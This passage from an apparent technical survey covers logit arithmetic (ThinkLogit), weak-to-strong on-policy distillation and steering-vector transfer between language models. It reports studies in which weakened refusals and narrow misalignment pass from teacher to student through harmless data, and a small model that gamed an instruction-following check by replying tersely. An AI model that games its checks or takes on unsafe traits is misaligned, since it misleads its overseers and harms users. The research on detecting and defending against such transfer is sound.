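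Errors are also more likely to build up over a long answer. Suppose the guidance ruins an answer at one token in 5,000 on average. A 100-token answer would avoid such an error 98% of the time, but a 6,000-token answer would avoid one only 30% of the time. This estimate is a little too pessimistic, since a model that checks its work can recover from a bad step. But the small models have to help with that recovery in a text they didn't write, on mathematics that may be too hard for them.

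### The experiment

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ThinkLogit, which uses the proxy-tuning formula with a guidance strength of 1. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that normally gives short worked answers. The contrast pair was a 1.5-billion-parameter base model for mathematics and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training that base model on 800,000 long answers from its much larger reasoning model, R1.

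Three of the six benchmarks were sets of problems from American school math competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023). A fourth was the hardest level of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems. The other two were GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level science questions, and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and averaged the scores. The last column of the table gives the scores of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on the same 800,000 answers.

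| Test (% correct) | Small reasoning model alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit with preference training | 32B model, fully fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
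| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 |

ThinkLogit raised the target's average by 7.5 points, or 21.5% in relative terms, and closed about 30% of the gap to the fully fine-tuned model. It closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, another fine-tuned version of the target. Direct training on only 1,000 examples gave s1.1-32B more than twice the gain that ThinkLogit achieved.

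The small model was already better than the target on three of the six tests, so comparing ThinkLogit with the target alone overstates the benefit of combining the two models. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit more than doubled the target's score, from 8.3% to 19.2%, but the small model scored 18.8% on its own. With 30 problems and eight tries at each, the difference between ThinkLogit and the small model is one correct answer out of 240. Using the better of the two models on each test would give an average of 37.5%, and ThinkLogit's average is 5.0 points higher.

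The science and programming results are more convincing. On GPQA Diamond, the small model scored 28.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, yet the pair raised the target's score from 36.9% to 41.8%. The small model can't have supplied the scientific knowledge, so it must have changed how the target used its own.

### Longer answers and better ones

Guided answers are much longer, and extra length alone might have helped. Zhang and colleagues compared ThinkLogit with "budget forcing", which replaces the token that ends an answer with the word "Wait" so that the model has to carry on. Zhang and colleagues gave the exact figures in the first version of their paper:

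| | AIME 2025, % correct | Average tokens | AMC 2023, % correct | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target alone | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Budget forcing | 7.1 | 8,003 | 49.1 | 7,990 |
| ThinkLogit | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| ThinkLogit at half strength (α = 0.5) | 5.8 | 4,282 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| ThinkLogit at α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 4,875 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Budget forcing made the target model write more than ThinkLogit did and lowered its accuracy. The model often repeated its conclusion in a loop. This was a harsh version of budget forcing, since answers averaged about 8,000 tokens and so nearly all of them ran to the limit. But putting one long worked example in the prompt also made answers longer and less accurate.

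Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "alternatively" were rare in the target's own answers and common in the guided ones, which supports the same conclusion. Counting words is a crude measure, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, but some of the checking was clearly real. In one problem about a cubic polynomial, the small model answered 100 and the target answered 55. The combination began to write a Python program, abandoned it after writing "Wait, this is not going to work", did the algebra by hand, rechecked a substitution, and reached the correct answer, 15.

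Other answers failed in ways that short ones couldn't. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The combination correctly worked out that a player facing 21 counters can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This mistake hid the repeating pattern that solves the problem, so the combination went back to working out positions one at a time and ran out of space.

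The method is also more sensitive to its settings than the main results suggest. Half-strength guidance was worse than none, cutting the AMC score from 57.2% to 36.6%. Perhaps a half-guided model starts rechecking its work but can't follow through with a correction. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave the first 100 tokens unguided, because guidance from the start made the output repetitive. Without this delay, the AMC score was 50.9%, again below the unguided score. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the pair changed the most tokens at the start of the output.

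### Training the small model as a guide

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to solve problems alone, not to correct a larger model. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO uses the implicit reward from the previous section. For a question x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, training maximises

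log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where r(x, y) = β log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p_old is the small reasoning model before this extra training. The score improves when the model makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

To build the pairs, Zhang and colleagues had both models answer harder problems from the MATH training set five times each. The small model was right about 65% of the time and the target about 43%. They collected 11,974 pairs in which the target's short answer was right and the small model's long one was wrong, to teach the small model to leave the target's correct answers unchanged. They also collected 43,209 pairs in which the small model was right and the target wrong, to teach it to correct the target's mistakes more strongly. Training used a random 10,000 of the pairs.

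The average over all six tests rose only from 42.5% to 43.5%. Mathematics improved from 39.8% to 41.5%, while programming fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, which makes sense because all the pairs were about mathematics.

Both kinds of disagreement seem to matter in training the small model. With the original small model as its guide, the target scored 62.2% on AMC 2023. Training the small model on the full mixture of pairs raised the score to 63.7%. Training it only on pairs that favoured its own answers lowered the score to 57.2%, and training it only on pairs that favoured the target's lowered it to 51.9%. Training it to imitate R1's correct answers gave 60.9%, also below the original, so poorly chosen extra training can make the small model a worse guide. The full mixture's gain of 1.5 points is about five correct answers in 320, so its benefit on this test is not well established.

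As an alternative to ThinkLogit, Zhang and colleagues trained the target on the small model's reasoning, using 10,000 correct answers and a large LoRA, and concluded that it didn't help. The AIME 2025 score stayed at 8.3%, but the AMC score rose from 57.2% to 61.6%, almost as high as with ThinkLogit, and the answers averaged 1,040 tokens instead of 4,343.

### When the vocabularies differ

The models in the main experiment share a vocabulary, so their logits line up token by token. To guide models from other developers, Zhang and colleagues matched each token in one vocabulary with the closest token in the other. They measured closeness by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The matching has to be done only once, before the models run.

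With this matching, the same small Qwen pair improved three larger models on MATH-500: Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B. EXAONE gained the most, 25.9 percentage points. The matching works well for common words, which most vocabularies contain, but less well when the vocabularies divide text differently. If one vocabulary has a single token for "512" and the other has a separate token for each digit, the closest match for "512" is a single digit, and the guidance for that digit is applied to the whole number.

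*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* needs no matching, because its algorithm, ByteSampler, works on bytes, which have the same 256 possible values for every model. This is difficult because a model's probabilities are for tokens. For example, after "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because in training it never saw " world" split into " wor" and "ld". After "Hello" alone, it gives the single token " world" a probability of 0.03.

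ByteSampler therefore finds every token sequence that the model's own tokenizer could have produced for the text, allowing the last token to run past the end. For "Hello wor", these sequences include "Hello" followed by " world" and "Hello" followed by " work". ByteSampler then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue the text with "l", those that continue it with "k", and so on. This gives a probability for each possible next byte, which can be used in the proxy-tuning formula even if the models have different vocabularies.

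Listing every possible division of a random 100-character passage would take about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens of computation on average. Discarding the divisions that the tokenizer would never produce reduces this to 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 for ordinary processing. But writing byte by byte is still slow because a typical token contains several bytes. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced generation speed from 183 to 37 bytes a second.

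The small OLMo 2 pair succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B on word problems using ByteSampler, which makes output nearly five times slower. Those solutions are short, and the slowdown matters much more when an answer runs to 6,000 tokens.

### Transferred or elicited

Zhang and colleagues describe their method both as eliciting long reasoning and as transferring it. These claims differ because only eliciting assumes that the target model could already backtrack and check its work.

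In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for elicitation. They used the same formula with small models trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation. They first took 50 answers from a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B and checked, token by token, whether its base model would have made the same choice. The base model's top choice matched 95.2% of the time, and the disagreements fell mostly where the trained model started a check or a new approach. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the base model was always continuing text that the trained model had written. But if training changes so few token choices, a small model may be able to learn most of those changes.

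With a 14-billion-parameter pair, the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH-500 rose from 68.6% to 80.7%, compared with 81.3% for direct reinforcement learning. Over six mathematics tests, the pair recovered an average of 84.8% of the gain from direct training. As with ThinkLogit, the smaller model alone achieved much of this performance, averaging 53.5% against 56.2% for the combination. The method was less sensitive than ThinkLogit to guidance strength and gave reasonably good results at strengths from 0.3 to 1.5.

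*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that just fixing the first two tokens of a base model's reply can bring the model close to its reinforcement-trained version. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that "Alright" is one such cue for Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues compared ThinkLogit with forced length and a worked example, but not with a cue like this. That comparison would be a good test of how much the pair adds.

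Reinforcement learning may still teach a model something new if it goes on long enough. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers interpret as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 activation patterns linked to reasoning that were nearly absent early in training and clearly present by the end.

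The small model in ThinkLogit's main pair was trained by distillation, which seems to have taught it ways of reasoning that its base lacked. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models by adding steering vectors for particular kinds of step, such as checking a result. The trained reasoning model decided when to add each one. This recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models when the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it came from distillation. For the two models in ThinkLogit's pair, it recovered essentially nothing. Venhoff and colleagues note, however, that their steering vectors may just have been inadequate.

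The 32-billion-parameter target probably had more latent ability to elicit. Venhoff and colleagues recovered between 12% and 32% of the gap between that target and its distilled version, depending on the test. So ThinkLogit probably both elicits ability the target already has and adds some from the small model. The GPQA result looks like elicitation, because the small model had so little scientific knowledge to add. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the small reasoning model with a 7-billion-parameter one, the AIME 2024 score rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. A stronger small model shouldn't make that much difference if the pair only had to get the target to check its work. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report the 7-billion-parameter model's own score, so some of the improvement may simply reflect that model's ability.

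### The cost of running three models

ThinkLogit does not train the target model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning it would take eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Adding the two small models raises the total from 32 to 35 billion parameters, which still fits on the same two cards used to run the target alone. Speed fell from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second, mainly because their program ran the three models one after another. Running them in parallel should recover most of the lost speed.

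The longer answers add even more time. At those speeds, the target takes under two minutes for an average AIME 2025 answer, and the combination takes about 13. A fully fine-tuned reasoning model also writes long answers, but it runs a little faster and is right far more often. A fine-tuned version of this target is free to download, so borrowing makes more sense for models that have no such version, or for trying out a small model's training before paying to repeat it at full size.

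All of these targets are far behind the models of late 2026, which already reason at length. The closest test of a target that already does so used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the fully fine-tuned model from the table. Zhang and colleagues guided it with a small model trained with reinforcement learning after distillation. The target's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025, much less than the gain for a target of the same size that did not already reason at length.

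## Weak-to-strong on-policy distillation

Proxy-tuning and ThinkLogit don't change the target model, so the small models have to run whenever the borrowed skill is used. An alternative is to use the combination only as a teacher, training the target until it makes the combined predictions by itself and the small models are no longer needed. Several research groups did this in 2026 with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student model generates. Here the student is the target, so it is larger than the small models it learns from.

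### Scoring the student's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives a student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the example answers don't contain them. In reinforcement learning it does write its own answers, but an automatic check gives one verdict on the whole answer, which doesn't show which of several thousand tokens went wrong. On-policy distillation takes the better half of each. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training reduces the loss

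L = E[ Σ KL( p_student(· | s_t) ‖ p_teacher(· | s_t) ) ]

where s_t is the question plus the answer up to token t, the sum runs over the tokens, and E is the average over questions and over the answers the student writes.

A common shortcut is to compute the reward, log(p_teacher / p_student), only for the token the student wrote. In the worked example of proxy-tuning, the target alone gives "mat" a probability of 67% and "sofa" 24%, while the three-model combination gives them 17% and 77%. With the target as the student and the combination as the teacher, the reward is about −1.36 if the student writes "mat" and about +1.14 if it writes "sofa". Training therefore makes "mat" less likely the next time this text comes up.

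### Why a weaker teacher holds the student back

A student that minimises this loss perfectly becomes a copy of its teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that the student then copies everything about a weak teacher, including what it learned in training, the preferences it had before that training, and the errors it makes because it is small.

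*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation from a weaker teacher lowered a student's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%. The student was R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's long answers. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning, which scored 51.3%.

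The teacher's performance limits the student less strictly than the loss suggests, though. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs on school and competition mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Whenever the teacher was the smaller model, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. But with the smallest teachers, accuracy also declined most clearly after that peak, and wherever accuracy fell, the score measuring agreement with the teacher kept rising. A student can therefore surpass its teacher and then get worse as it imitates the teacher more closely, so it matters when training stops. R1-Distill-7B may have had so little to gain from a small teacher because it already reasoned at length, whereas these students had received only basic instruction training.

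Bao and colleagues also tried passing the skill up through models of increasing size. Each chain peaked at a lower score than a student that learned directly from the smallest teacher. The teachers in between had higher scores than the smallest one, so a high score evidently doesn't make a model a good teacher.

### A teacher built from the student

W2S-OPD, the method in Yu and colleagues' paper, keeps the loss and replaces the teacher. At each position, a frozen copy of the student and two smaller models produce logits, which combine into

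p_teacher = softmax( z_base + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

The term z_base comes from the student before training, z⁺ from the small model with the skill, and z⁻ from the small model without it; α is the guidance strength. This is the proxy-tuning formula, used here as a training target.

As in proxy-tuning, the subtraction cancels the small models' shared weaknesses. The combined teacher also stays fairly close to the student, which makes it easier to learn from. Yu and colleagues found that a small α gave worse results than ordinary distillation because it injected too little of the skill. A large α lowered most scores again. They set α to 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code.

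Their student was Qwen3-8B, and they tried three kinds of contrast pair:

| Contrast pair | Model with the skill | Model without it | Student's mathematics average | Student's code average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the student before training) | – | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| After and before reinforcement learning | Trained 4B | Original 4B | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Larger and smaller | 4B | 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
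| Correct and wrong hint | 4B given a correct hint | The same 4B given a wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The mathematics average covers four sets of competition problems, with 32 answers to each problem, and the code average covers three programming tests. Training took 100 steps of 64 questions each. Running three frozen models instead of one teacher added only 20% to the time per step, because most of that time is spent generating the student's answers.

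### What the Qwen3 student gained

The pair from before and after reinforcement learning allows the most useful comparison, because the trained 4B model can also serve as an ordinary teacher.

| | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B after reinforcement learning (the teacher) | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 8B after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 45.7 | 59.7 |
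| 8B after ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B after W2S-OPD | 51.8 | 60.9 |

Ordinary distillation from the same small teacher accounts for about 85% of W2S-OPD's gain, raising the student's score from 17.0 to 46.5. The subtraction added the other 5.3 points, which brought the student to 51.8 and past its teacher.

On code, the student scored just below the teacher, at 60.9 against 61.5. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with proxy-tuning, where the combination usually did worse on code than the small code model alone.

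Yu and colleagues ran the student, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, so it didn't reason at length before answering. Much of its improvement in mathematics may therefore be ability it already had and wasn't using. The student also improved on science questions after training only on mathematics. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small teacher's 51.8%. That also fits the idea that training elicited existing ability, though ordinary distillation did nearly as well, at 54.4%. The differences on IFBench, a test of following instructions, were small. The student started at 26.3%, ordinary distillation lowered its score to 25.9%, and W2S-OPD raised it to 27.0%.

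Learning two skills at once did not reduce performance on either. A single student, trained with a mathematics pair on mathematics questions and a code pair on code questions, averaged 52.1 on mathematics and 61.1 on code.

### Pairs that need no training

The larger-and-smaller pair, which resembles the setup in contrastive decoding, is the most surprising of the three. Neither model had extra training, and both were worse at mathematics than the student, with averages of 14.9 and 1.7. The difference between them still raised the student's average from 17.0 to 23.0. A pair with a narrower gap, 4B and 1.7B, raised it to only 21.7. Nearly half of the first pair's six-point gain came from one of the four problem sets, where the score went from 9.0 to 20.1, so the size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the average.

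The hint pair gained 1.4 points on mathematics and needs a reference solution for every training question. It may partly just give away the answer. Yu and colleagues classified the 1% of tokens that each pair favoured most by their role in the solution. For the hint pair, 16.4% of those tokens belonged to the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens.

Planning rose from 8.6% of all tokens to 15.7% of the tokens the reinforcement-learning pair favoured most, while carrying out the working fell from 40.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in proxy-tuning, where the pair helped more with choosing what to calculate than with calculating it.

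### The difference as a reward

Feng and colleagues developed nearly the same method, Direct-OPD, but without a combined teacher. It trains the student to maximise the small pair's implicit reward, token by token, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. As in emulated fine-tuning, the ideal solution is the proxy-tuning combination, here with guidance strength 1/β, so Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD have the same target model.

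The results are a better test of weak-to-strong transfer because two of the students started well above the teacher. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter pair whose trained member scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 raised R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. Copying the same teacher had made R1-Distill-7B worse. Imitation seems unlikely to explain Qwen3-4B's gain, since the teacher was 21 points behind it before the student's training began.

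Qwen3-1.7B gained ten points in about four hours on eight graphics cards. Feng and colleagues compare this with another project that trained the same model directly with reinforcement learning, which took at least a week on 32 cards to reach a similar score. However, the four hours exclude the small model's reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 cards took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Starting from nothing would therefore save about half the training time, and the large savings come from reusing a pair that already exists.

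Long answers caused problems for Direct-OPD, as they did for ThinkLogit. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave an average of 48.8% on two years of AIME problems, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that far into an answer, the text is unlike anything the small models would generate, so the ratio between their probabilities becomes large and meaningless. They also found that a higher average reward could accompany lower accuracy. To address this, they adjusted β during training to keep the average reward near zero.

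### Whether the difference is a ceiling too

Subtraction removes the small model's old habits from the target, but the new target still contains only what a small model managed to learn. Park and colleagues argue that this is a ceiling of its own. In their alternative, OPRD, the student does ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic check, and the small pair only changes how strongly each update pushes. If g is the update to the student's logits and d is the direction of the pair's difference, scaled to length one, the new update is

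g′ = g + λ (d · g) d

With λ = 0.5, the part of the update along d grows by half and the rest stays the same. When the check produces no update, g and g′ are both zero, so the pair cannot move the student by itself. Updates against the small model's direction also grow, after a gradual start, because the check supports them.

OPRD averaged 60.8% on one mathematics test and two logic tests, with 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students. W2S-OPD averaged 49.2%, ordinary distillation 45.7%, reinforcement learning alone 45.4% and Direct-OPD 37.8%. These are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast each method learns as well as its final result. The comparison also isn't quite even, because OPRD checks answers throughout training and the two difference methods never do.

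Direct-OPD's poor results against ordinary distillation don't necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, whose students were in a different position. The students here started far behind their teachers, at 11% against 57.5% on one of the logic tests, and a student that far behind gains a lot just by copying. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that training on the difference beat ordinary distillation mainly when the teacher was weaker than the student.

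### Sampling first, training afterwards

Yang and colleagues avoid on-policy training. Since the ideal result is a combination of frozen models, they can test that combination before training anything. In their method, inference-time-guided rejection fine-tuning (IT-RFT), the combination writes one answer to each training question. The method discards answers that fail an automatic check, stop short or degenerate into repetition. It then fine-tunes the student on the rest, and the trained student runs without the other models.

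The main difficulty is the "NetMessage" problem from contrastive decoding. Suppose the trained small model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the untrained one gives it 10⁻⁹. Both probabilities are practically zero, but their ratio is 1,000. If the student gives the same token a probability of 0.01%, multiplying by 1,000 and rescaling raises it to about 9%, provided the other tokens' ratios are near one.

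IT-RFT therefore gates the difference. If at least one of the small models gives the token a probability of 10⁻⁴ or more, the gate leaves the difference unchanged. If neither does, the gate sets any increase to zero but keeps any decrease. Contrastive decoding used the large model's probabilities to decide which tokens to consider, but IT-RFT uses the small models' probabilities because the gate is meant to test whether those are reliable. The gate mattered most for code, where adding it took the combination from worse than the small trained model to better.

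Yang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics, code and instruction following together. They compared IT-RFT with Direct-OPD, using a separate pair for each subject, and with Δ-MOPD, which merges the signals from several pairs.

| | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT-RFT | 33.9 | 68.3 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 14.8 |
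| Δ-MOPD | 31.0 | 69.7 | 35.8 | 45.5 | 100.4 |
| Direct-OPD | 31.8 | 67.6 | 34.8 | 44.7 | 108.4 |

IT-RFT had the best average and used about a seventh of the computing time, partly because the student wrote only one answer per question, compared with four in Direct-OPD, for the same number of questions. Training the small models takes extra computing time for all three methods.

The source of the answers mattered more than their number. Qwen3-14B alone solved more of the training questions than the combination did, supplying 3,467 correct answers compared with 2,623. But the student scored higher on competition mathematics after training on the combination's answers (36.1%) than after training on Qwen3-14B's (33.1%), probably because the combination includes the student, so its answers are closer to what the student would write. When trained only on its own 209 correct answers, the student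 scored 20.8%.

Running the combination first also helps choose a teacher using little compute. Yang and colleagues saved copies of each small model at four points in its reinforcement learning. The combination's scores with these copies broadly followed those of students trained with Direct-OPD, except with the earliest code model, where the combination did much worse than the trained student.

Yang and colleagues would have chosen the wrong teacher for instruction following if they had looked only at scores. Between steps 200 and 400 of its training, the small model's score kept rising while its median reply length fell from 152 words to 22 and the share of replies under five words rose from 8% to 40%. Very short replies presumably pass an automatic check of formal requirements easily. Yang and colleagues noticed the change because they also read the statistics of the replies, and they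 used the step-200 model. With the later model, the contrast pair's difference would have included terseness as well as the skill.

### What else travels with the skill

Terse replies are easy to see, but researchers have found that traits can also pass from teacher to student through data that shows no visible trace of them. They call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of whole numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

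Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a dangerous trait gets through. They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter chat models to varying degrees and had each one answer harmless questions. They then trained fresh copies of the original models on those answers, plus control copies on answers from the unweakened models. The measure is

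transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model complied with. For Qwen2.5, the ratio rose steadily to 0.61. At that point the teacher complied with 92% of the requests, its student with 60%, and the control student with 6%. Llama 2 held out longer. Its student complied with only 5% when the teacher complied with 45%, but beyond that point the ratio was between 0.25 and 0.32. All the training questions were harmless, so reading through them would not have revealed the problem.

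That experiment trained students on text the teacher had written. On-policy distillation might seem safer, since the student writes everything itself, but Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that it passes on more. They used teachers that had learned to give bad answers in one narrow area, and counted how often a model's answers were coherent but harmful, false or unhelpful. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a broad set of harmless questions as training material, the rates were:

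| | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's text | 57.6% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 67.2% |

In a similar test on Qwen3-14B, removing the student's own bad answers before each update made no difference, but changing the questions did. When Llama's training material was mathematics, on-policy distillation led to a rate of 24.5%, much lower but still more than three times the original. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which bad behaviour the student picks up, and the training material determines how much.

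Both studies used whole teachers, whereas W2S-OPD, Direct-OPD and IT-RFT use differences between models. The studies' findings probably don't apply much to these methods for traits that a small model had before the skill training, since subtraction removes most of those. Subtraction doesn't protect against traits acquired during the skill training.

This is exact if the student starts out as the same model as the untrained member of the pair and α = 1. Then z_base and z⁻ cancel in the formula, so the combined teacher is the trained model. Askin and colleagues' students and teachers started from the same model, so their on-policy result is also about transferring a difference from one model to another of the same size.

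It is less clear what happens when the student is larger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a starting point, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* found it substantially weaker across different models. By these findings, an 8-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter pair should be safer. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can cross between models when the training questions are broad enough. The difference methods also act directly on the student's probabilities rather than through hidden patterns in text. If skill training made the small model more willing to answer a harmful request, the difference will push a larger student the same way whenever such a request comes up in training. IT-RFT does train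 on text, but the text comes from a combination built on the student itself, which closely resembles a shared starting point. Outside mathematics and code, Yu and colleagues tested their student on science and instruction following, which would not reveal whether it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

Defences are at an early stage. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes "liminal training", which penalises the student for moving away from its starting point and varies the penalty's strength during training. This greatly reduced unwanted traits while keeping much of the improvement on the task. But Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that liminal training failed to stop a trait from passing between small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Developers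 also usually don't know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking hidden traits without knowing them in advance.

Distillation also passes on good behaviour, apparently more easily than bad. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher on ordinary questions unrelated to safety. Every form of distillation brought the students' rate of misaligned behaviour back close to the original model's, whereas bad teachers had passed on only part of their behaviour. They suggest that the extensive safety training these models received earlier may explain the difference.

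## UNLOCK and the transfer of internal activations

Distillation removes the need to keep running the small models, but it still requires training the target. Steering the target's activations requires neither. Researchers run the contrast pair on a few hundred questions, turn the difference between the pair's activations into one vector per layer, and add those vectors to the target's activations whenever it runs. Translating the vectors is difficult because the small models' activations usually differ in size from the target's.

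### Activations and steering vectors

A token's activation is a list of numbers, and each layer adds its results to that list. The list has 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the difference between two points as a direction.

Moving activations in certain directions changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways. To find a direction for writing French, researchers could run the model on French and English prompts and subtract one average activation from the other:

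v = (average h(x) over prompts with the behaviour) − (average h(x) over prompts without it)

While the model writes, they add this steering vector at a chosen layer:

h ← h + α · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. In logit arithmetic the small models compute a new difference at every token, whereas a steering vector stays the same regardless of the text.

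### A linear map from a small model to a large one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that models trained on the same data, with the same division of text into tokens, have linearly related activations:

h_large(x) ≈ A · h_small(x) + p

where A is a matrix and p a fixed offset. They reason that the training data contains features that any good model should detect, such as French text or a mention of dogs. Each model's activation is then a sum of feature vectors, weighted by how strongly the text shows each feature. If both models detect the same features equally strongly, and differ only in how they lay them out, a matrix can convert one layout into the other.

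Bello and colleagues fitted A and p by running ten million tokens of text through both models and minimising the distance between the two sides of the formula. They used layers at similar relative depth. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so p should cancel out and A alone should be enough to translate the vector, but they add p anyway.

Bello and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B. With a vector for dogs, the larger model continued a passage about religion with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" In a more systematic test, the model chose between two answers to questions about its own conduct, such as whether it would prefer to work unobserved, and the researchers measured the difference between the two answers' logits. In most tasks, the small model's vector and the large model's own vector gave strongly correlated results. The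 small model's vector for refusal also worked about as well as the large model's own, although each measurement averaged only 15 answers.

Their direct evidence for a shared set of features is much weaker than their steering tests. They took 16,384 feature vectors that an interpretability tool had found in each model, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and reported an error of about 114. If each vector has length one, as is usual with such tools, the whole set has size √16,384 = 128, so the map leaves almost 80% of the squared size unexplained. A map from unrelated vectors would do about as well.

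Bello and colleagues left open how far apart in size the two models can be. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that makes reasoning shorter and less hesitant. When the direction was linearly mapped into larger Qwen3 models, it had the same effect in every one tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with its strength tuned for each model. *VERS* also used a tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. The tool recovered 63% of the variance in the small model's own activations, but only 33% to 39% when linear maps connected it to models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. A linear map can therefore preserve a useful direction even when most of the other information in the activations is lost.

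Linear maps don't always work, however. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, got mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

### How UNLOCK works

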